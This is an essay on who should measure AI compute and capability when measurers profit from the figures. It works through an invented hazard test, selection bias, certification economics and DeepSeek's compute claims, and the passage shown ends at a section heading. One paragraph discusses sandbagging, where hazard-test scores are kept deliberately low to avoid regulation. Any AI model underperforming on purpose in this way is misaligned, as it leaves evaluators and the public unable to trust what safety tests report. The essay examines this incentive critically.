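# Who should measure AI compute and capability when the measurer profits from the result?

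## What is measured, who measures it, and who gains from the figure?

Companies that build artificial intelligence report how much computation a training run took, how many questions a model answered correctly on a standard test (a benchmark), and which dangerous tasks it failed at. Other people act on these figures, though hardly any of them could repeat the measurements themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists them: buyers choose products partly by test scores, investors and public funders move money towards high scorers, journalists report who is ahead, and regulators, who cannot observe a model's abilities directly, work from public results, audits and incident reports.

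Most figures on AI compute and capability come from someone with a stake in them. The developer sells the model, and the outside firm that tests it may depend on the developer's fees. This raises the questions of who should do the measuring and when a figure from an interested party is good enough.

There are three kinds of figure. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where a FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. It is a physical quantity with one correct value once people agree which training runs to count. Developers calculate it from chip time, or from the size of the model and its training data. An evaluation result is the score that a particular version of a model gets on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. A capability claim is a statement of what a model can or cannot do. No instrument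 can measure this directly, so people infer it, usually from evaluation results, and much of the trouble starts with that inference.

### From a score to a sentence

In an invented example, a company called Alder wants to know whether its model, Heron, could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Alder has a test of 200 short-answer questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Professional virologists average 60% on it, and Alder has a written rule that any model scoring at least 60% gets extra safeguards before release.

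Alder's staff ask Heron each question once, with ordinary settings. It answers 62 correctly, for a raw score of 31%. When the staff read the answers, they find that Heron refused many of the questions because it was trained to decline requests about pathogens. A refusal counts as a wrong answer but doesn't show whether Heron could have answered correctly. A copy of Heron that doesn't refuse scores 40%.

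The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Heron reaches 49% with a search tool for scientific papers and somewhere to keep notes. The staff then rewrite the instructions and raise the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it answers, and the score rises to 57%. All of this is elicitation, the prompting, tools, compute and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance.

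Alder's testers record Heron's score of 57% as below the 60% threshold. Its managers write in their summary that Heron falls short of expert virologists. Its press office then announces that Heron cannot help anyone to make a biological weapon. Nobody has lied, but the announcement claims far more than 114 correct answers can show.

Even the first step is uncertain. With 200 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200)), so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 50% and 64%, a range that includes the threshold. The margin may well be wider. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to tune their prompts and settings on one part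 of a test, as a rule of thumb 70–80% of it, and to report results only from the rest. If Alder followed this advice, it would have about 50 questions left to report on and a margin of nearly 14 points. If it tuned and reported on the same 200, the 57% may be too high, because the staff may have found instructions that suit only those questions.

The number of attempts also matters. If Heron answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in five independent tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether an amateur could tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and Alder's test doesn't measure that.

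Alder could also have stopped at any stage. If it had stopped at 31%, it would still have been comfortably far from the threshold and could have issued the same press release after less work. The network's guide warns that without effective elicitation, evaluators may badly misestimate what a model can do. This matters most for claims that a model cannot do something. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, a developer needs grounds for thinking that nobody with better tools or more patience would get further. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, uses "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a safety claim about a model, and lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in such reasoning.

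Claims about AI models also go further than the tests support, in ways that flatter the models. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker support for a claim about scientific questions in general, and it largely fails to support the claim that the model reasons at graduate level, since the questions cover only three sciences and one format. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but their method needs no special equipment. It consists of writing down what the developer claims and what the developer tested, then checking whether the two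 match.

### Measuring, verifying, auditing and certifying

People use terms such as "testing", "verification", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and a company can gain a good deal from this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, distinguishes them. Testing, its nearest term to measurement, means determining a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a claim about past events or existing results is true. Auditing means gathering information and comparing it with requirements fixed beforehand. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a thing meets its requirements. When the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration.

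In Heron's case, running the 200 questions is measurement. Checking the logs to see whether Heron got 114 right is verification, and so is checking a training compute figure, the example given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An auditor would ask whether Alder followed its own rule about thresholds and safeguards, and a certifier would sign a statement that it had. A verifier could confirm the 57% without asking whether the questions were any good. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want "auditing" in AI to cover both checking the company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices afresh, with access to non-public information.

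A certifier needs a requirement to certify against, and AI evaluation has little that could serve as one so far. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field lacks technical standards for testing the most capable models, and that results from different assessors are hard to compare.

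ISO/IEC also divide those who do the checking into three groups. A first party provides the thing being checked, and this group includes its designers, owners, investors and promoters. A second party has a user's interest in it, as do customers, purchasing agencies and regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. So if Alder hires a laboratory and dictates the questions, the settings and the wording of the report, the work is first-party even if the laboratory's name is on the cover.

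However, the definition of a third party has a gap. A rival company technically qualifies because it is independent of Alder and has no plans to use Heron. Excluding the rival requires another ISO/IEC term, impartiality. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from someone else's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so a measurer can have one without the other.

### The forms a stake can take

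A party has a conflict of interest when it produces, pays for or certifies a measurement and also has a stake in the result. The term describes the party's position, not how honestly or carefully it measures, so an honest tester who owns shares in the company being measured still has a conflict.

The plainest case is selling the thing measured. Developers do this, and so do chip makers who publish the speed of their chips. Brundage and colleagues call the developer's position a structural conflict: the company that wants to release a model soon is also the one that decides whether it is safe to release, and its safety staff may feel pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. (Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and those organisations could expect more work if audits became usual.)

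Some assessors are paid by the companies whose products they assess. Many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, and can easily come to depend on those companies. Charging the same fee whatever the result does not remove this dependence, because the assessor may still expect the next contract, or continued access to the models, to depend on a favourable report. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for leading AI developers, all paying equally, would need seven of them to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the field is large enough for those limits and suggest that AI may need a higher one.

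An evaluator can also earn money from a developer through other business. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a firm that sells a developer data for improving its model and also evaluates that model. Such a firm has a reason to write test questions on which its client does well.

Share ownership is hard to avoid because many of the people who understand the most advanced models hold equity from working for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may find it difficult to sell their shares quickly. An auditor whose pension is in an index fund may own small stakes in several developers without having chosen to.

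A company that measures its competitors' products can gain from giving them low scores. For example, *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. It ranks eleven products from other companies, several of them competitors. *IBIB* discloses this prominently and acknowledges that readers cannot check results that rest on a private set of questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that every evaluator should disclose. Readers can learn from such a disclosure that an evaluator has a stake, but not how much that stake affected the result.

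Governments also have a stake in the results, even though they don't sell models. A ministry may want its country's companies to appear ahead of foreign ones, or behind them when it is asking for a larger budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it wants to build trust and support confident adoption of AI, a reasonable policy that also gives it a mild preference for favorable test results.

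Assessors can also have personal and ideological ties that a register of shareholdings will not reveal. They may be judging the work of former colleagues, or hoping to join them. The usual remedy is a waiting period between jobs. An assessor also gains in reputation when a result supports a view they have argued for years, such as a poor safety test result for someone who says AI is dangerous, or a failure at arithmetic for someone who says it is all hype.

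### Which way each claimant gains

The directions below follow from what each party stands to gain. They are not findings about how any of them behaves.

| Who makes the claim | Figure | Direction of gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, to customers | Score on coding, science or reasoning | High | Sells the product |
| Developer, to regulators and the public | Score on a hazard test | Low | Permits release, with fewer safeguards |
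| Developer, to a regulator | Training compute | Low | Avoids duties that begin at a set number of FLOP |
| Developer, to customers and engineers | Training compute behind a given score | Low | Suggests efficiency |
| Developer, to investors | Training compute | High | Suggests scale and the means to stay ahead |
| Chip maker | Speed of its chips in use | High | Sells chips |
| Benchmark owner | Differences between models on its test | Large | Keeps the test in use |
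| Evaluator that the developer pays | Any of the developer's figures | Whichever the client prefers | Brings the next contract and continued access |
| Rival vendor | Scores of other companies' models | Low | Wins customers |
| Government | Scores of domestic models | High or low | Shows a national lead, or a need for spending |
| Campaigner against AI risks | Score on a hazard test | High | Supports the case for restrictions |
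| Sceptic about AI | Score on any ability | Low | Supports the case that the claims are hype |

The developer appears five times in the table, and it sometimes gains from a high figure and sometimes from a low one. For the same training run, it may prefer a low compute figure in a filing and a high one in a pitch to investors. A high test score on a single ability can also both help and hurt the developer. Skill at finding software flaws is a selling point to a company that wants to protect its systems, but under the developer's safety rules it may be a hazard that delays the release.

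A developer can want the same model to look strong on a capability benchmark and weak on a hazard test. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). On a hazard test, extra effort can only make the model look more dangerous. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) argues that as models improve, developers have stronger incentives to understate what their models can do in order to avoid regulation. A developer can get much the same result without deliberate understatement by not trying very hard on the test.

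The incentive varies somewhat. A frightening hazard score may be good publicity for a company, because customers take it as a sign of power. But in general, anyone who has both sets of results should compare the test conditions before comparing the scores. If Alder gave Heron twenty attempts and a full set of tools for its coding score, but one attempt and a bare prompt for the virus questions, then part of the difference between the scores comes from the conditions Alder chose, and no one can tell how much from the scores alone.

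## When does a stake in the result make a measurement unreliable?

Alder can mislead people about Heron using only true numbers, by choosing the test conditions. Much of the damage that a stake does to a measurement happens this way. Companies sometimes invent results, but that is clear misconduct that others can expose. It is harder to know what to do about a true number that its publisher picked out of many.

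### How a true number misleads

Alder's staff have three reasonable options each for the instructions, the tools and the reasoning effort, which gives them 27 ways to run the same test. An outsider would have trouble objecting to any of them. If the staff look at the scores before choosing, they will tend to pick a setting that scored high partly by chance.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that Alder tests 27 equally good variants of Heron and publishes only the best score. (The number comes from a real leaderboard, whose story comes later.) Each score has a standard error of 10 points, which means that luck typically moves it about 10 points up or down. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The expected exaggeration is therefore

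10 points × 2.0 = 20 points.

The usual 95% margin around the published score, 19.6 points either way, will miss the variant's true score about half the time instead of one time in twenty.

The first few extra variants add most of the exaggeration. The expected exaggeration is 5.6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 25 with a hundred. Using four times as many questions halves the standard error, and so halves the exaggeration. The 20-point figure also depends on the errors being independent. Variants that answer the same questions tend to have errors in the same direction, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would fall to 14. If the variants really differ in quality, the winner probably is better than average, though part of its lead is still luck. Alder could easily remove the exaggeration by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing the second score.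 On a hazard test, where Alder would prefer a low score, publishing the worst of the 27 gives a score about 20 points too low.

A stake in the result can also bias judgement. Someone at Alder has to decide whether a half-right answer counts as right, or whether an odd transcript is a fluke. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, review the psychology of such decisions to explain why financial auditors approved accounts that they should have challenged. People with a stake, including professionals, look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without noticing.

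Moore and colleagues call this gradual process "moral seduction". They illustrate it with an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets that pass too, because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are actively involved in a cover-up. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they did not reconstruct it from the files.

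They also cite experiments in which people were more cautious about making a self-serving proposal than about approving someone else's. If the same holds for AI evaluation, an evaluator who reads and signs Alder's draft report provides a weaker check than one who marks the answers before seeing Alder's marks.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's public statements matched their private judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed their own biased assessments rather than knowingly saying what suited their side, so a penalty for lying would have done little to correct them.

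Researchers dispute how far this applies to working auditors. The 2006 review concedes that there is only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire its auditor makes audits worse. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. More data would help, but proof in any single case will be rare, because auditors who don't know they are biased have no reason to write anything incriminating.

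### What a reader can infer

A reader who knows that Alder is selling something can discount Alder's claims. How much this helps depends on whether the reader can verify them.

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

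For a worked case, say that Heron's true success rate at some job could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. A customer wants to rely on Heron exactly as much as the true rate warrants. Alder wants the customer to act as if the rate were 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. Exact announcements cannot work here. If the customer believed them, Alder would add 10 points, the customer would learn to subtract them, and Alder would add more. A coarse statement can survive. With a gap between the two sides of *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of ranges that Alder can credibly tell apart is the largest whole number *N* for which

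2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a 10-point gap between the true rate and the rate Alder wants customers to act on, Alder can credibly report only two ranges, below 30% and above 30%. A customer who hears "below" acts as if the rate were 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" acts as if it were 65%. When the true rate is exactly 30%, Alder wants the customer to act on 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so Alder gains nothing by shifting the boundary. With a 1-point gap, Alder could distinguish seven ranges, and with a gap of 25 points or more, it could convey nothing about the rate.

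According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, people with identical interests can tell each other everything, but talk between people with directly opposed interests conveys no information. Stockbrokers' advice was nearly as uninformative in 2000, when the NASDAQ index fell by 41%. Moore and colleagues, citing a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, report that 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations that year were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold".

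Readers do much better when they can verify whatever Alder chooses to show, because Alder can then withhold a result but cannot lie about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in the same year, began the study of this situation, in which readers should take silence as a sign of a bad result. Suppose companies' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers assume a score of 50 for any company that publishes nothing. Every company above 50 will then publish. The silent companies now average 25, and once buyers realise this, every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the company with the lowest score has no reason to publish.

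This would make compulsory disclosure unnecessary, but it depends on conditions that often fail for AI. One is that buyers know that the company has a score. Suppose each company has only an even chance of having run the test, and those that haven't cannot prove it. Companies that scored below 41 can then stay silent and pass for untested companies, and buyers will rate the whole silent group at 41. (The cut-off *t*, as a fraction of 100, solves *t*² + 2*t* = 1.) Even if nine companies in ten had run the test, those scoring below 24 could do the same.

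Buyers also have to notice that a result is missing, which is harder with hundreds of obscure benchmarks than with one famous one. They have to know which results the company would consider bad. If Alder doesn't mention Heron's skill at finding software flaws, it may be hiding a poor score from customers or a high one from a regulator. Publishing also has to have few drawbacks, and a company may have a legitimate reason not to publish, such as protecting a trade secret or withholding a result that would help criminals.

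A verified figure can still omit important information. A reader can confirm the best of Alder's 27 scores from the test logs without learning about the other 26. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and AI companies' claims fall at different points along it. A downloadable model's score on a public test is close to verifiable disclosure, while the claim that "Heron cannot help anyone to make a biological weapon" is close to cheap talk.

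### What a paid certifier reveals

An outside certifier could verify measurements that readers cannot check themselves. But a certifier that depends on fees has its own reasons to reveal more or less of what it finds, even if it never lies.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can choose what to publish. In a range of settings, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. For example, buyers might value products at anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. If the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, buyers can't tell which products are better, so they pay the average value of 50 for any certified product. Every seller will then pay a fee of just under 50, because it would get nothing without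 the certificate. If the certifier published exact values instead, only sellers whose products were worth more than the fee would apply, and it could earn at most 25 per product on the market.

Real certifiers are rarely that extreme, but many withhold details. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label on American home products shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives exact information on energy use.

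Coarse certificates can still be useful. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that a certifier makes a market more efficient, although sellers still provide lower quality than they would if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when producers can invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to do so.

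Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) finds that competition can make matters worse among credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay. In its model, an agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The borrower sees the rating and pays only if it wants it published. Some investors allow for this, while others take ratings at face value. Under a broad range of conditions, two agencies serve the market worse than one, because the borrower can go to both and publish whichever rating it prefers. Using only the most favourable of several measurements is called shopping.

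Borrowers can benefit from shopping for ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakes a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A borrower with a bad investment who approaches two agencies instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one good rating from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8²). With three agencies, the chance is 49%. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), cited by Bolton and colleagues, show that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop, even when agencies truthfully report what they know.

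Lizzeri and the ratings researchers differ largely because they make different assumptions about buyers. Competition helps when buyers ask why a certificate is missing, but it can hurt when many of them don't. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for AI test results, since most readers don't know how many tests a company commissioned.

In the ratings model, agencies also inflate ratings more for borrowers who bring large or repeated business. If borrowers had to pay in advance, whatever the rating, agencies would lose their reason to inflate. But borrowers could still shop around for the best rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating a borrower asks for. They add that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into getting the rating right, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

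Rating agencies reply that they could not afford to be lax, because their reputation is all they have to sell. Put simply, honesty pays when

chance of discovery × future income lost > gain from a favourable report.

If a falsely favourable report brings in $1 million and being caught would cost $10 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of being caught is above 10%. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time.

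How strongly reputation disciplines a rating agency also depends on economic conditions. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on factors such as fee income, default rates and the job market for analysts. In a boom, few investments fail, so few bad ratings come to light. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, defend the agencies with a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. They draw attention to regulators' reliance on ratings rather than to payment by issuers, but they accept that some distortion will always remain because those who buy ratings need not reveal them.

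The result of Mathis and colleagues suggests that concern for its reputation may not keep a small AI evaluator honest if it earns nearly all its income from a few developers. Even a large firm with plenty of other business can fail, although it should have more to lose. Arthur Andersen was such a firm, and it approved the accounts of Enron, WorldCom and Waste Management. According to the 2006 review of auditing, one reason may be that a partner's career can depend on a single client even when the firm does not.

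### The argument for an independent measurer

The case for taking a measurement out of interested hands has four premises:

1. The measurer gains or loses by the result.
2. The measurer has discretion over how to obtain, select or describe it.
3. The people who rely on the figure cannot check it.
4. A wrong figure would be costly.

If all four hold, someone without the same stake should make the measurement or repeat it. The case for this is much weaker if any one of them fails. For example, a greedy shopkeeper does little harm if the scale is sealed or the customer has a scale too.

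Almost every measurer has some stake in the result, so knowing that a stake exists is only informative if we also know its size. In the cheap-talk example, a gap of 1 point left most of the information intact, while a gap of 25 points destroyed it. A company can also have a strong interest in accuracy. Alder's engineers need to know which variant of Heron is best before they spend more money on it. The figures they use for that choice are probably more reliable than the ones in the press release, so outsiders have good reason to ask for them.

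Reporting training compute leaves the measurer less room for choice than making a capability claim does. A fixed test procedure also removes choices, but if everyone must use the same prompt and tools, some models will do badly because the procedure doesn't suit them. This is a serious fault in a hazard test, since a company can follow the rules exactly and still report a falsely reassuring score.

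A stake in the result is more likely to make a measurement unreliable when outsiders cannot check it. *Believe Only What You See* contrasts two kinds of credit rating. Analysts could check a company's bond rating against public information about its business and balance sheet. Outsiders could often hardly check the ratings of structured products, which bundle many loans together, because the prospectuses contained so little information about the loans.

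An AI company can make its claims easier to check by publishing its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then rerun the published tests, try better prompts and train the model to stop refusing requests. This may be enough independent measurement for ordinary benchmark scores. It is less useful for checking training compute, because the weights reveal the model's size but not how much data the company used or how many training runs it discarded. Testing after release is also too late to contain a dangerous capability, because the company cannot recall the copies. If a company sells access but keeps the weights private, customers can still repeat public tests, but they normally cannot get the version without safeguards.

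Rivals can also do some of the checking. If Alder exaggerates Heron's coding score, its competitors lose sales, and they have the skill and money to rerun the test. Their own figures will be biased the other way, but a reader who can verify both sides' evidence may learn a good deal from the dispute. This works much less well for hazard tests. A falsely low score harms the public, who mostly don't know that the test exists. A competitor might expose the error, but that could lead to stricter rules that the competitor would also have to follow.

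Reputation and liability could, in principle, keep a measurement reliable even when its audience cannot check it. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) starts from Klein and Leffler's theory that sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. That works only if buyers find out about bad quality. Customers who buy Heron for coding will learn within weeks whether it codes well, so Alder has reason to be careful about what it promises them. But a false claim that Heron cannot help to make a pathogen might go undetected for years, and it might take a disaster to expose it.

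The threat of a lawsuit has similar limits. The 2006 review describes legal accountability for auditors as uncertain, slow and confined to the worst cases, while pressure from clients is immediate. Liability also works poorly against unconscious bias. It is hard to sue a company for reporting the best of 27 true scores if it never claimed there was only one. Liability should work better where the company has made a precise written promise to a customer who can prove a loss. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so liability would deter too little.

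Suppose an independent check costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 10% to 4%. It is worth paying for if the mistake would cost more than about $3.3 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.06). A customer who picks the wrong writing assistant loses far less, and a dangerous release could cost far more. Alder's willingness to pay is a poor guide to the check's value, because Alder would bear the fee and the delay while strangers would bear most of the harm.

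The four premises leave out the need for the independent measurer to be competent. The people with a stake often know the most, and accountants used to defend their consulting work by saying it helped them understand their clients. This argument has some merit. Suppose Alder's experts overstate a score by 6 points on average, with a random error of 3, while an outsider has no bias but a random error of 8. The experts' typical total error is √(6² + 3²), or 6.7 points, so on a single measurement they are more accurate than the outsider. If each side averages four independent measurements, the typical error falls to 4 points for the outsiders but only to 6.2 for Alder's experts, because averaging does not remove bias.

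The outsider in that example makes only random errors, but a real outsider may also be biased. An outsider who doesn't know Heron well will get less out of it, and on a hazard test Alder would prefer a score that is too low. Using an independent tester who lacks skill and access could therefore make such tests less reliable. It may be better to let Alder's engineers help draw out Heron's best performance, as long as the outsiders choose the questions and see every run.

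## How far can published training-compute figures be trusted?

Training compute should be easier to check than a test score. Developers can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. When developers publish enough detail for both methods, readers can compare the two estimates.

### Two formulas and one training run

The first formula is

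training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to then adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter.

The second formula is

training compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation.

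A chip's peak rate is the most arithmetic it could do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the workload achieves. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50% in its methods guide, *Estimation*.

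The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to try both. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so the first formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone who put in all 671 billion by mistake would get a figure 18 times too high.

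DeepSeek also reports using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have done about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of about 33%, well within the usual range.

That 33%, though, is calculated from DeepSeek's own figures, so it shows that the reported tokens and chip-hours are consistent with each other, but not that either is true. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, and halved both in print, the result would still be 33%. The check would catch a false figure that clearly didn't fit the others. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours for the same tokens, the implied utilisation would have been an impossible 185%. Of the main inputs, outsiders can confirm only the parameter count, because DeepSeek released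 the model's weights.

A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives more figures that are consistent with the first report. It reports training on 272.8 billion tokens a day with 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what the first report gives for pre-training, the main stage. The paper also puts the work per token at 250 billion FLOP, compared with 222 billion from the first formula. The difference is probably mostly attention, the step that relates each token to the others, which the formula ignores. With the higher figure, the total becomes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and utilisation in pre-training becomes 39%, the same utilisation the paper reports. This agreement makes a careless mistake look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate misreporting because DeepSeek wrote both papers.

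Even an honest utilisation figure depends on the method of calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 44% if the count includes attention arithmetic that efficient software skips, and 39% if it doesn't. Epoch AI got 23% for the same run because it divided by the chips' higher peak rate at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. An outsider who combines a percentage from one source with a peak rate from another can easily get the training compute wrong by a factor of nearly two.

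The typical range can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for its main training stage while the run was steady, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Someone who knew only the chips and the hours, and assumed 30–50%, would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8.

### The $5.6 million and the 50,000 chips

DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said explicitly that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Those omissions are large. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for only a minority of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend on computing for research and development.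 But in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models caused technology shares to fall, many people took the figure as the cost of developing a leading model.

Critics then disputed how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, head of the data supplier Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have "about 50,000 H100s", which American rules barred from sale to China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously", as Fortune (2025) reported. Wang's company sold training data to DeepSeek's American rivals, and Musk ran one of them, xAI.

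In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, said they believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Only about 10,000 of these were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. They put server spending at about $1.6 billion. They refer readers to the firm's own Accelerator Model for the details, and part of the post is behind a paywall. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports Patel's figure as at least 20,000 chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. The two figures are compatible if the other 30,000 were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, but Patel and colleagues mention "orders for many more" H20s without making clear how many had arrived.

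Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, another competitor, had called for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier. He argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls even more important, and Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that some of DeepSeek's chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled". Nvidia, which would lose Chinese sales under stricter rules, said that DeepSeek had fully complied with the controls, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. DeepSeek also had reasons to report using few chips and no banned ones. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* suggests that a story about doing more with less also helps a company's morale.

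Almost everyone in this dispute had something to gain, but they were mostly arguing about how many chips DeepSeek had, not how many chip-hours it used for the training run. A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Using all 50,000 equally well would have supplied the 2.788 million chip-hours in about 56 hours. If correct, the critics' estimates therefore contradict the popular belief that a company could reach the same point with $6 million and nothing else, but not DeepSeek's figure for the training run. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting, and thought the chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. This opinion helps show that the figure is plausible, but Epoch based it on DeepSeek's own numbers.

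DeepSeek later provided a small test of outside estimates. Its R1 model is V3 with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a question and learns from those that score well. DeepSeek at first gave no compute figure for this stage. Epoch estimated that it cost about $1 million, but warned that it had guessed two important settings from DeepSeek's earlier work. Eight months later, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If that figure is right and covers the same work, Epoch's estimate was about 3.4 times too high.

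It is again unclear what the headline figure of $294,000 covers. TechSpot describes 80 hours of training on 512 H800s, or about 41,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost only $82,000, so the $294,000 must include other stages or assume a much higher price. It is also far too small to include V3 itself, so it makes little sense to compare it with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive gave for training a whole model.

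### When the developer publishes nothing

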